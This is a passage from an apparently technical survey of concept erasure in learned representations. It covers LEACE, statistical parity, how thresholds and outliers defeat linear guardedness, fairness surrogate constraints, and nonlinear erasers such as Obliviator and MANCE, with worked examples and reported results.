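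Erasing a concept with many components can destroy much of the representation. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) studies what a medical model learns from raw data beyond the features that experts use, so its Z is an embedding of those expert features. In the paper's toy example, X has four independent factors. The expert features contain one of them exactly and noisy copies of the other three, with correlations of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. The cross-covariance matrix then has rank four, and the only P that satisfies the equation is the zero matrix. This P removes the factors with a correlation of 0.3 as completely as the one with a correlation of 1. The paper's method therefore removes only directions whose correlation reaches a threshold, which keeps the two weakly shared factors but gives up linear guardedness.

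## Statistical parity, accuracy and ranking under equal averages

People usually erase gender to make another model fairer, such as one that scores job applicants. They want to know whether that model will treat men and women alike, even though its task label W is unrelated to gender. Equal class averages guarantee that a linear model gives men and women the same average score, but not that decisions based on the score will treat them alike.

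### The parity theorem

A function f of the representation has statistical parity with respect to Z if its average output is the same in every class:

E[f(X) | Z = z] = E[f(X)] for every z.

*LEACE* proves that every linear predictor has statistical parity if and only if the class averages of X are all equal. Parity of linear scores is therefore also equivalent to linear guardedness.

Suppose first that every class average equals E[X]. Because the predictor is linear, its average output is its output at the average:

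E[b + WX | Z = z] = b + W E[X | Z = z] = b + W E[X] = E[b + WX].

Now suppose that every linear predictor has statistical parity. A predictor that outputs one component of X is linear, so that component has the same average in every class. This applies to each component, so the class averages of X are equal.

The proof doesn't depend on the loss or the task, so the guarantee covers any model whose score is linear in the guarded representation. If the average representations of two classes differ by δ, the same calculation shows that their average scores differ by w·δ, where w is the model's weight vector.

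This is useful when the score is itself the outcome. A linear model that sets the size of a loan would lend the same amount to men and women on average. But most decisions are yes or no, and statistical parity then usually means that each group gets a "yes" equally often. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) measures it with the "80% rule", which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports and which says that one group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other's.

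The definition above covers both meanings, because the average of a function that outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" is its acceptance rate. The theorem does not cover acceptance rates, because a yes/no function is a step function of x, not a linear one. *LEACE* lists parity for every "linear classifier" among its equivalent conditions, but the theorem applies to linear scores before any threshold.

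### A guarded concept that a threshold predicts with 90% accuracy

In the following data, a typical example lies close to zero and an outlier lies far away on the other side:

| Class | 90% of examples | 10% of examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | −1 | 9 | −0.9 + 0.9 = 0 |
| Z = 1 | 1 | −9 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

X has an average of zero in both classes, so it linearly guards Z. Logistic regression returns a constant, and the LEACE eraser would leave the data unchanged because there is no covariance to remove. Yet the rule "yes if X is above 0" accepts 90% of the class Z = 1 and 10% of the class Z = 0. It predicts Z correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess when the classes are equally common. The acceptance rate for Z = 0 is 11% of the rate for Z = 1, far below the 80% rule's threshold.

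Making the outliers rarer and more distant makes this worse. Let p be the share of outliers in each class. If typical examples stay at −1 and 1, the averages remain zero when the outliers lie at a distance of (1 − p)/p on the other side:

| Share of outliers | Distance from zero | Acceptance rate, Z = 0 | Acceptance rate, Z = 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 99 | 1% | 99% | 99% |
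| 0.1% | 999 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Accuracy can come as close to 100% as one likes but never reach it, because classes with equal averages are never strictly linearly separable.

### Why convex losses miss the rule

In both classes, a logistic regression with score wx has a cross-entropy of log(1 + e<sup>−w</sup>) at a typical example and log(1 + e<sup>9w</sup>) at an outlier.

| Weight w | Loss at typical examples | Loss at outliers | Average loss | Accuracy |
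|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 1.241 | 0.704 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 4.511 | 0.878 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.313 | 9.000 | 1.182 | 90% |

Any positive weight gives the 90% rule but increases the average loss. Cross-entropy has a slope of one half, up or down, at a score of zero. Because it is convex, a weight w lowers the loss at a typical example by at most w/2 and raises it at an outlier by at least 9w/2. Typical examples are nine times as common, so the decreases could at best cancel the increases, and the curvature of the loss makes the average rise. The error rate counts every mistake as 1, however far the example is from the cut-off, so the outliers add at most their share of the data to it. Discretised log-linear models also limit the loss from a single mistake, and they do detect the rule.

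The table also suggests that a logistic probe's measured accuracy can be misleading. Accuracy here depends only on the sign of w. If training stops just short of the optimum, the probe has 90% accuracy at a weight of 0.0001 and 10% at −0.0001. In both cases its loss is practically the same as a constant predictor's.

### Ranking

AUROC measures how well a score ranks examples, without choosing a cut-off. Here it is the probability that a random example with Z = 1 has a higher value of x than a random example with Z = 0. There are four kinds of pairs:

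| Value for Z = 1 | Value for Z = 0 | Probability of the pair | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.81 | Z = 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.09 | Z = 0 |
| −9 | −1 | 0.09 | Z = 0 |
| −9 | 9 | 0.01 | Z = 0 |

The AUROC is therefore 0.81. If a share p of the examples are outliers, it is (1 − p)², which is 0.98 when p is 1%.

He and colleagues point out that AUROC stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the score, because it depends only on the order of the examples. An average also depends on the distances between them, so moving a few extreme examples further out can make the class averages equal without changing the ranking.

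Moving a single example can be enough to make the class averages equal. Take 500 examples with Z = 1, all at x = 1, and 500 with Z = 0, of which 499 are at x = 0 and one is at x = 2. A cut-off of 0.5 misclassifies one example in 1,000, the AUROC is 0.998, and logistic regression reaches a cross-entropy of about 0.02 nats. Moving the example at 2 to 500 makes both class averages 1. The cut-off still misclassifies one example and the AUROC is still 0.998, but no linear predictor beats a constant under any convex loss.

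An audit that trains a logistic regression to predict Z and reports its AUROC would miss all of this. On the data used to fit the eraser, the optimal logistic regression outputs a constant, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5, as He and colleagues note. This value does not bound the AUROC of other linear scores, such as x itself.

An AUROC of 0.5 does not guarantee equal acceptance rates either. Suppose a score is normally distributed with average 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2 in the other. A random member of either group is equally likely to outrank a random member of the other, so the AUROC is 0.5. An employer who accepts only applicants with scores above 2 would take 2.3% of the first group and 15.9% of the second. When the cut-off is high, a difference in spread is therefore enough to make acceptance rates differ under equal averages, even without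 outliers.

### Guardedness measured by accuracy

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a second definition of guardedness that addresses thresholded decisions directly. It has the same form as the one based on V-information, but uses accuracy in place of cross-entropy. Let A<sub>V</sub>(Z | X) be the highest accuracy that predictors in the family V can reach when they see X, and A<sub>V</sub>(Z) the highest they can reach without it. An eraser h ε-guards X in terms of accuracy if

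A<sub>V</sub>(Z | h(X)) − A<sub>V</sub>(Z) < ε.

In the 90% example the difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the data fail this criterion for any ε up to 0.4, although their V-information for log-linear models is zero.

Ravfogel and colleagues motivated the definition with a different example, in which a classifier on balanced data always gives the correct class a probability of 1/2 + Δ. If Δ is 0.001, the classifier is always right, but its cross-entropy is only 0.002 nats below that of a constant predictor. A single classifier can therefore be accurate and still have a high loss. But V-information depends on the best predictor in the family, and a log-linear model that is always right can bring its loss close to zero by scaling up its weights, so the family's V-information would be 0.693 nats. The example works only for a family that limits how confident predictors can be, such as discretised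 models with δ = 0.501. The 90% example needs no such limit, so it supports their point better.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if the two classes of Z are equally common and an eraser ε-guards X against linear classifiers in terms of accuracy, then the decisions of any linear classifier with two labels have an independence gap of at most 4ε. This gap is the sum, over the two labels, of the absolute difference between the classes of Z in how often they receive that label.

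Their proof turns the task classifier into a predictor of Z. Let r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>0</sub> be its acceptance rates for Z = 1 and Z = 0, and suppose r<sub>1</sub> is at least r<sub>0</sub>. Guessing Z = 1 after every "yes" and Z = 0 after every "no" has an accuracy of

½ r<sub>1</sub> + ½ (1 − r<sub>0</sub>) = ½ + ½ (r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>0</sub>).

This guess is a linear classifier of X, so its accuracy must be below ½ + ε, which gives r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>0</sub> < 2ε. If r<sub>0</sub> is larger, reversing the guesses gives the same result. The rates of "no" differ by the same amount as the rates of "yes", so the sum of the two differences is below 4ε. In practice, usually only the acceptance rates matter, and they differ by less than 2ε.

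The bound cannot be tighter, because in the 90% example an accuracy gain of 0.4 comes with a difference of 0.8 in acceptance rates. It holds however unevenly Z is distributed within the task's classes. For instance, nurses may be mostly women, as long as men and women are equally common overall. The argument fails with more than two task labels, because the region where a classifier predicts a given label may have several flat sides, while a linear predictor of Z has a single flat boundary.

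If two groups' acceptance rates differ by at most 2ε at every cut-off on a score, the score's AUROC lies within 2ε of 0.5. With a margin of ε = 0.02, acceptance rates differ by at most 4 percentage points and AUROC lies between 0.46 and 0.54.

The proposition requires a limit on how far the best linear classifier can beat a majority guess. On the erased biographies, log-linear models beat it by at most 2%, but this result does not establish that limit because the models minimized cross-entropy. In the 90% example, minimizing cross-entropy yields 50% accuracy, while a better linear classifier reaches 90%.

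Class balance matters to the proposition. Suppose only 10% of examples have Z = 1, all with x = 1. Of the examples with Z = 0, 20% also have x = 1 and the rest have x = 0. At x = 1 there are 18 examples with Z = 0 for every 10 with Z = 1, so the best guess is Z = 0 for either value of x, and X does not improve accuracy over a constant guess. But a classifier that accepts every example with x = 1 accepts all of those with Z = 1 and a fifth of those with Z = 0. Log-linear models detect this difference easily because the class averages of x are 1 and 0.2.

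| Data | Gain in accuracy | V-information for log-linear models | Acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical examples and outliers, balanced classes | 0.4 | 0 | 10% and 90% |
| One rare class | 0 | 0.143 nats | 20% and 100% |

Weighting the examples so that both groups count equally restores the bound. The rule then has a weighted accuracy of 90% in the second dataset, and its gain of 0.4 again matches a difference of 80 percentage points.

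On balanced data, accuracy-based guardedness is the stricter of the two criteria when it holds exactly. If it holds for every positive ε, no linear classifier can beat a coin toss, so every half-space (everything on one side of a hyperplane) must contain the same fraction of each class. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all weighted sums of a vector's components determine the vector's distribution, so X has the same distribution in both classes and is therefore independent of Z. Verifying a positive margin for every linear classifier is hard, but checking one given score is easy, because sorting the examples by score gives the acceptance rates at every cut-off.

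### Covariance as a proxy for decision rates

Zafar and colleagues used the same property of average scores to train fair classifiers, years before anyone linked it to guardedness. They wanted acceptance rates that satisfied the 80% rule or a similar one, but could not build such a rule into training directly. The ratio of two acceptance rates is not convex in the classifier's weights. It also stays constant until the decision boundary crosses an example, so gradient descent cannot use it to update the weights.

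Their substitute is the covariance between the sensitive attribute and each person's signed distance from the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with weights w, and with the score as the measure of distance, it is

Cov(Z, w·X) = q(1 − q) w·δ,

where q is the frequency of Z = 1. Training then minimizes an ordinary convex loss while keeping this covariance between −c and c, where a smaller c is meant to bring the acceptance rates closer together. On real data, Zafar and colleagues found that the method gave fine control over fairness, often at a small cost in accuracy.

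If c is zero, the weights must be orthogonal to δ. Mean projection, which removes the direction δ from the data, leaves the same set of classifiers, because a score computed from the projected data depends only on the part of w orthogonal to δ. Training under the strict constraint is thus equivalent to unconstrained training on representations that linearly guard Z. Erasure applies more broadly, since it restricts every linear classifier trained afterwards rather than one classifier during its training. But linear guardedness shares the constraint's weaknesses as a proxy for decision rates.

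A derivation in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) makes the main weakness visible. It replaces the yes-or-no decision with straight lines. If every score u lies between −M and M, the decision, coded 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", is at most 1 + u/M and at least u/M. Taking averages in each group gives

r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>0</sub> ≤ 1 + w·δ/M.

The paper notes that this leads to the constraint of Zafar and colleagues. But when w·δ is zero, the inequality shows only that the acceptance rates differ by at most 100 percentage points, which is always true.

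A more informative bound has to take into account how unevenly the examples lie around the boundary. Suppose every score is at least m and at most M away from zero. The average for Z = 1 is then at least r<sub>1</sub>m − (1 − r<sub>1</sub>)M, since accepted examples score at least m and rejected ones at least −M. By the same reasoning, the average for Z = 0 is at most r<sub>0</sub>M − (1 − r<sub>0</sub>)m. If the two averages are equal, rearranging gives

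r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>0</sub> ≤ (M − m)/(M + m).

When every example is equally far from the boundary, equal averages guarantee equal rates. In the 90% example, m is 1 and M is 9, and the bound of 0.8 equals the actual difference. For real data with some examples very close to the boundary and others far away, the bound is close to 1, so it guarantees little.

In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) similarly trace both unfair and unstable results to examples far from the decision boundary, which can dominate any proxy that grows without limit. They recommend replacing the raw score with an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1. In the 90% example, the ordinary sigmoid of x averages 0.66 for Z = 1 and 0.34 for Z = 0, so a proxy of this kind would reflect the difference that the covariance does not. In their experiments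 on three real datasets, their version generally improved fairness and stability at comparable accuracy. However, an S-shaped function is not convex, and a constraint built on it has no simple solution like setting a covariance matrix to zero.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, criticise the covariance constraint for ignoring the classifier's constant term. Changing the constant moves the cut-off and can change every decision, but adds the same amount to everyone's score and so leaves the covariance as it was. The 90% example has zero covariance at every cut-off:

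| Cut-off | Acceptance rate, Z = 0 | Acceptance rate, Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 100% | 90% |
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 10% | 0% |

Even which group is favoured depends on the cut-off. Equal acceptance rates do not always imply a covariance close to zero in a large sample either, although Zafar and colleagues state that they do. If one group's scores are split equally between −1 and 3, and the other's between −1 and 1, a cut-off at zero accepts half of each group, but the average scores are 1 and 0, so the covariance is not zero.

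Lohaus and colleagues found that flexible classifiers tend to create such outliers even outside constructed examples. A complex model can satisfy the covariance constraint by changing its scores for a few selected examples, which reduces accuracy only slightly and barely affects the acceptance rates. In their test with 1,000 training examples from Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, tightening the constraint had no effect on the difference in acceptance rates unless they also kept the model simple. An eraser fitted to a finished model doesn't lead the model to create outliers, because the model can't adapt to it. The risk is greater if developers train a network with erasure built in. *LEACE* proposes this for future work but warns that training might find ways around the constraint.

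Lohaus and colleagues instead adjust the strength of a fairness penalty until the two groups' measured acceptance rates are equal. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the difference in rates changes continuously with the strength of the penalty. So if one strength favours one group and another strength favours the other, some strength in between makes the rates equal. This method needs a particular classifier and cut-off, which someone releasing representations for others to use doesn't have.

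### Equal rates and equal errors

Even equal acceptance rates do not ensure that a classifier works equally well for each group. *Fairness Constraints* by Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), an extended version of the earlier work, illustrates this with a fictitious classifier that decides which pedestrians the police should stop and search for weapons. The pedestrians are three men and three women, and two in each group are armed.

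| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People stopped | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Unarmed people stopped | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Armed people missed | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The classifier stops men and women at the same rate, but makes no mistakes about men and two about women.

When the task label is more common in one group, equal prediction rates can force unequal errors. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men are nurses, and a classifier must label 30 people in each group as nurses. It can recognise at most 30 of the 50 female nurses, or 60%. It can recognise all 10 male nurses, but must also mislabel 20 other men. A perfect classifier would violate statistical parity, because it would label 50 women and 10 men as nurses.

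The alternative standard, equality of opportunity, requires each group to have the same true positive rate, which is the share of people qualifying for a "yes" who get one. Lohaus and colleagues give the example of a bank that offers everyone who is likely to repay the same chance of a loan, whatever their group. On the biographies, the *LEACE* eraser cut the gap in these rates between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier recovered two fifths of the lost accuracy but raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction.

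Both classifiers compute linear scores from the same guarded representations, so by the parity theorem each gives men and women the same average score for every profession on the data used to fit the eraser. Yet one has almost twice the gap of the other, so equal average scores do not determine the gap. The theorem also does not imply that men and women have equal average scores when the averages include only people in one profession.

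The remaining errors also still partly followed the gender make-up of the professions. The correlation between the share of women in a profession and women's advantage over men in being recognised correctly was 0.867 before erasure and 0.392 after erasure but before refitting.

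## Nonlinear predictors and full independence

A threshold on a linear score can reveal a concept even when its class averages are equal. Predictors that use curves, absolute values or several thresholds can reveal more. Only independence between X and the concept Z prevents every predictor from revealing Z. If X is independent of Z, its distribution is the same in every class, so every function of X, including X itself, has the same average in every class. Equal class averages do not guarantee independence, because the values can spread more widely in one class than in the other, as in the four-example data.

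### Two normal distributions with the same mean

Suppose two classes are equally common and X follows a normal distribution with mean 0 in both, but its variance is 1 when Z = 0 and 9 when Z = 1. X linearly guards Z, yet a value far from zero probably comes from the class Z = 1. The most accurate rule picks the class with the higher density at x. The densities are equal when

e<sup>−x²/2</sup> = (1/3) e<sup>−x²/18</sup>,

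which gives x² = (9/4) log 3, so x is 1.57 or −1.57. The best rule predicts Z = 1 outside this interval. A linear classifier has only one cut-off, so it can catch only one of the two tails:

| Rule for predicting Z = 1 | Correct when Z = 0 | Correct when Z = 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| x is above 1.57 | 94.2% | 30.0% | 62.1% |
| The absolute value of x is above 1.57 | 88.4% | 60.0% | 74.2% |

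As a score for predicting Z, x has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while |x| has an AUROC of 0.80. The log-odds of Z = 1 are (4/9)x² − log 3, which is linear in x². A log-linear model given x² can therefore use all of the roughly 0.19 nats of information that X carries about Z, while one given only x can use none of it.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* shows that guarding Z against quadratic predictors requires the classes to have equal covariance matrices as well as equal means. If the representations are bounded, meeting the conditions for every polynomial degree is equivalent to independence from Z.

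Equal class means are enough for full independence if every class is normal with the same covariance matrix Σ. A normal distribution is determined by its mean and covariance matrix, so these classes differ only in their means. An affine eraser Px + b gives every class the covariance matrix PΣP<sup>T</sup>. If it also makes the means equal, the classes have identical distributions, and no predictor, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart.

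Real representations do not generally meet this condition. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, erased three concepts from a middle layer of 13 language models, then trained a small neural network to recover each concept. They ran the LEACE eraser alone, and then also removed the two directions in which the classes' covariance matrices differed most. The average accuracies were:

| Concept | Majority guess | After LEACE | After also removing two covariance directions |
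|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety of a response | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

Unequal covariances explain almost all of the leak for sycophancy, as in the example with two normal distributions, but only part of it for gender. Removing more covariance directions did not help, so the rest probably comes from finer differences between the distributions.

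These accuracies may understate the leaks. In Gemma-3-12B, the network's accuracy on gender was 53.9% after LEACE, the same as a majority guess, but it rose to 60.6% after the covariance directions were removed. Removing directions cannot add information about gender, so the first network must have missed some.

### What one network layer can do

A neural network contains nonlinear predictors of its own, so guarding its input does not guard its later layers. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two ReLU units are enough to recover the concept from the four corners, where Z is 1 if the coordinates have the same sign:

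| Corner | Z | ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) | ReLU(−x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) | Sum of the two units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first unit averages 1 when Z = 1 and 0 when Z = 0. Because the class averages are no longer equal, a linear predictor applied to the next layer's output can beat a constant. If it uses both units, it can identify Z every time. The class averages also become unequal with the two normal distributions, where ReLU(x) averages 0.40 when the variance is 1 and 1.20 when it is 9.

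Linear guardedness holds after every possible ReLU layer only if X is independent of Z. Consider the unit ReLU(w·x + b). As b increases, the unit's average within a class rises at a rate equal to the share of that class for which w·x + b is positive. If both classes have the same average for every b, they also have the same share above every cut-off on w·x. If this is true for every w, X is independent of Z, by the same argument as for exact accuracy-based guardedness. But a trained network has a limited number of units with fixed weights, so it may or may not expose a particular concept.

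### Erasing at every layer

*LEACE* responds to this problem by erasing the concept again at each layer, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing:

1. Run the examples as far as the first layer, and fit an eraser to the representations that enter it.
2. Apply the eraser and pass the edited representations through the layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to the result, and continue in this way to the last layer.

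The order matters because each edit changes the input to later layers. Erasers fitted separately to the unedited model may therefore fail when used together.

The experiment on part of speech used about four million tokens to fit the erasers and another four million to measure the models' loss. The increase was not specific to LLaMA 7B (losses in bits per byte of text):

| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | Part of speech removed | Baseline using token frequencies |
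|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The random control removed equally many directions but had little effect, so the loss depends on which directions the eraser removes. This is good evidence that the models rely on linearly available information about part of speech. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the two Pythia models ended up worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only grammatical information could still use those frequencies, so the erasers probably disrupted other computations too.

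Concept scrubbing guarantees linear guardedness only where the erasers act, which in these models was the input to each transformer block. Every block contains nonlinear units, so it could compute the concept from a guarded input, as the two ReLU units do, and use it before the next eraser acts.

### The case for a linear criterion

Linear guardedness is provable and takes little compute to achieve. In a speed test by Avitan and colleagues, fitting and applying the LEACE eraser took 3.7 seconds, compared with about eight minutes for their own nonlinear method. LEACE can also update the covariances it needs as data arrive, without storing every representation.

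Networks also seem to encode many features along directions, so *LEACE* suggests that erasing a concept from them may not require nonlinear methods. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* partly supports this. It used LEACE to linearly erase class information from the images in three datasets, then trained nonlinear networks on the edited images. The networks learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss in every architecture, and making them wider did not remove this disadvantage. But they still learned, so they could use the remaining nonlinear information about the classes.

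The same experiments show that a stronger criterion can end up helping a network predict the class. Quadratic LEACE equalises the classes' covariance matrices as well as their means by applying a different affine map to each class. Pixel values start inside a box, and each map turns that box into a different slanted shape, which a network can learn to recognise. Two modern architectures learned slowly on the edited images at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and ended below the loss on unedited images. The data processing inequality does not rule this out, because the eraser uses each example's label as well as its pixels.

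*LEACE* also conjectures that protecting a concept from general nonlinear predictors is intractable without destroying the data, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. For example, X could contain an encrypted copy of Z, which someone with the key could read. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, nobody without the key could feasibly decode it or work out what to change in X to erase it. This is a worst case, and the argument doesn't show that trained networks produce such representations. If a known algorithm generated the data, one could instead break the link between the concept and the representation within that algorithm.

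*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies a setting close to that exception. It assumes that X has finitely many values, that no value occurs in more than one class, and that the eraser's designer knows the joint distribution of X and Z. It calls erasure perfect if the mutual information between h(X) and Z is zero. The information a perfect eraser keeps about X is then at most H(X | Z), the average entropy of X within a class.

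An eraser can reach this limit on the four-example data, where X is 1 or 5 when Z = 1 and always 3 when Z = 0. It leaves 1 and 5 unchanged and replaces each 3 with 1 or 5 by a coin toss. Both classes then contain 1 and 5 equally often, so the output carries no information about Z. It still carries 0.347 nats of information about X, which equals H(X | Z). Without randomness, an eraser can remove all information about Z only by mapping every X to the same value, which also removes all information about X.

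The eraser has to recognise that 3 belongs to the class Z = 0, so it must be able to extract the concept to remove it. *LEACE* conjectures that erasing a concept is generally at least as hard as extracting it. Extraction is trivial with three known values, but with language model representations it depends on a learned classifier, which may miss some information about the concept.

### Methods that aim for independence

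The argument for independence is strongest when someone else chooses the predictor. A hospital that shares embeddings of X-rays cannot make the recipients use linear models. Yet earlier nonlinear erasers often protected only against a specific family of predictors. Kernel methods, for example, compute fixed nonlinear features of X and apply linear erasure to them. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that predictors that are nonlinear in those features may still recover the concept. Linear erasure would ensure independence only if the features were approximately normally distributed.

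Obliviator, published in March 2026, uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which generalises covariance by adding up the squared covariances between many smooth functions of X and many functions of Z. For suitable families of functions, HSIC is zero only if X and Z are independent. Obliviator trains a neural network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping the output dependent on the original representation and, if available, on task labels. It alternates this training with a step that makes the remaining useful information easier to preserve.

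Akbari and colleagues tested BERT representations of the biographies and of two sets of tweets with race labels based on dialect. After the best earlier method, nonlinear probes were 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the majority label, but they were close to that baseline after Obliviator. Obliviator also lowered accuracy on the task, and lowered it more when the researchers skewed the tweets so that, for example, 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. They attribute the larger drop to biased estimates of HSIC. But in such data sentiment alone predicts the race label with 80% accuracy, so any complete eraser has to remove information about sentiment.

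*MANCE*, from July 2026, edits representations in small, repeated steps. It trains a nonlinear probe and computes how each representation would have to change to weaken the probe's prediction. It then applies only the part of that change that lies along directions in which nearby unedited representations vary. This restriction should protect other concepts, assuming that natural representations fill only a small, structured part of the space. Every eight rounds, the method trains a new probe to detect what the last one missed.

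The strongest version first applies LEACE and removes the two covariance directions. When accuracy on a second concept, such as profession, could fall by at most 5 points, this version lowered average probe accuracy to 53.9% for gender, 56.0% for sycophancy and 51.2% for safety, all within 0.2 points of always guessing the majority class. Under the same limit, it brought probe accuracy for gender to within half a point of chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none. However, Avitan and colleagues reported, for each model, the round in which accuracy on the test data was closest to chance, which makes the results look better than a stopping rule chosen in advance would. They also describe their results as measurements with a fixed type of probe, not as guarantees.

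### Perfect nonlinear guardedness

Simai and colleagues proposed a formal target in October 2026. Their encoder h computes an erased representation h(X), and a decoder tries to rebuild X from h(X) and the concept label. They call such a model perfectly nonlinearly guarded if it meets two conditions:

- h(X) has zero mutual information with Z.
- No other deterministic function of X that has zero mutual information with Z carries more information about X.

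A constant always satisfies linear guardedness, but the second condition here requires the encoder to preserve information. On the four corners, the encoder h(X) = x<sub>1</sub> meets both conditions. Its values, 1 and −1, are equally common in both classes, and a decoder that knows Z can recover x<sub>2</sub>, which equals x<sub>1</sub> when Z = 1 and −x<sub>1</sub> when Z = 0. So even a linear projection can achieve perfect nonlinear guardedness here. LEACE would not produce this projection, because the class averages are already equal and it would leave the data unchanged.

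The main theorem is that independence and exact reconstruction are together sufficient. For any deterministic encoder whose output is independent of Z,

I(X; h(X)) = H(X | Z) − H(X | h(X), Z).

The first term on the right does not depend on the encoder. The second is the uncertainty about X that remains once h(X) and Z are known. It cannot be negative, and exact reconstruction makes it zero, so no other encoder of this kind can keep more information.

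The theory assumes that X is a function of Z and a hidden variable U, which contains everything worth preserving. Different pairs of U and Z must give different values of X, and U must be independent of Z. The results on entropy also treat the variables as discrete. The independence of U is the hardest assumption to defend. In the biographies, profession is worth preserving but correlates with gender, so keeping all of it would reveal something about gender. In a simulation that gradually strengthened such a correlation, the concept stayed hidden, but the eraser lost more of the part of U correlated with the concept.

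The four-example data also violate the assumptions, because one class has two values and the other has one. The constant encoder still satisfies the definition on these data, since no other deterministic function is independent of Z. The coin toss would preserve more, however.

The theorem describes encoders that have reached both conditions, and training may not reach either. In practice, the method minimises reconstruction error plus a multiple of the estimated HSIC on a finite sample, and this optimization is not convex. Simai and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantees do not cover its convergence. They therefore tested the erased BERT representations with three further kinds of nonlinear probe:

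| Accuracy on the concept | Gender, biographies | Race, tweets labelled for mentions | Race, tweets labelled for sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Nonlinear support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

Most of these results are close to the accuracy of always guessing the majority class, and the eraser preserved much of the information about profession. With gender accuracy at about 56%, a classifier could still predict profession with about 74% accuracy. At the same gender accuracy, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 56%, or 61% when it could use profession labels during erasure. Simai and colleagues trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

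They also tested independence directly, on tweets that were not used to fit the eraser. The test compares the HSIC of the real data with its values after random shuffles of the race labels. If the erased representations were independent of race, the test would reject independence in about one sample out of 20. It rejected independence in none of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets and in four of 20 samples of 2,000. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it did so in 13 of 20 samples of the tweets labelled for mentions and in 10 of 20 of those labelled for sentiment. The trained encoder therefore does not meet the theorem's first condition, although the remaining dependence is weak enough that the test did not detect it with 1,000 tweets.

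## Guardedness on the fitting data and on new data

*LEACE* states its theorems for the true class averages and covariances, but in practice an eraser uses sample estimates. It makes the class averages exactly equal only in the sample it was fitted on, and they can still differ considerably in new data.

Conversely, a distribution can guard Z when a sample from it does not. Suppose X has 768 independent components with variance 1 and no connection to Z, so the distribution guards Z. In a sample with 1,000 examples per class, the two class averages of each component differ by about 0.045. Over all 768 components, this gives a distance of about 1.24 between the class averages, and a logistic regression fitted to the sample would use it.

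### An AUROC of 0.5 by construction

A common audit trains a logistic regression to predict Z from the erased representations and checks that its AUROC is close to 0.5. If the probe trains on the examples used to fit the eraser, the eraser always passes, because the optimal probe on those examples is a constant.

Testing this probe on new people doesn't help, because a constant prediction scores 0.5 on any data. Jin and colleagues treat such a result as an "algebraic sanity check". The check can reveal a bug in the eraser or a probe that has not converged, but it doesn't measure what an attacker with other training data could do. On celebrity photographs, where probes of this kind scored exactly 0.5, He and colleagues found that linear attackers with their own training data averaged 0.54 to 0.55 on new people.

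### How much of the difference survives

The size of the leak follows from the error in the estimated averages. He and colleagues sketch the argument for a concept with two classes. Choose coordinates in which the representation has variance 1 in every direction within each class and its components are uncorrelated ("whitened" coordinates). Let δ be the true difference between the class averages and δ̂ the estimate from n<sub>0</sub> and n<sub>1</sub> examples. Then

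δ̂ = δ + ξ,

where each component of the error ξ has variance 1/n<sub>0</sub> + 1/n<sub>1</sub>. With d components, the expected squared length of the error is

κ = d(1/n<sub>0</sub> + 1/n<sub>1</sub>).

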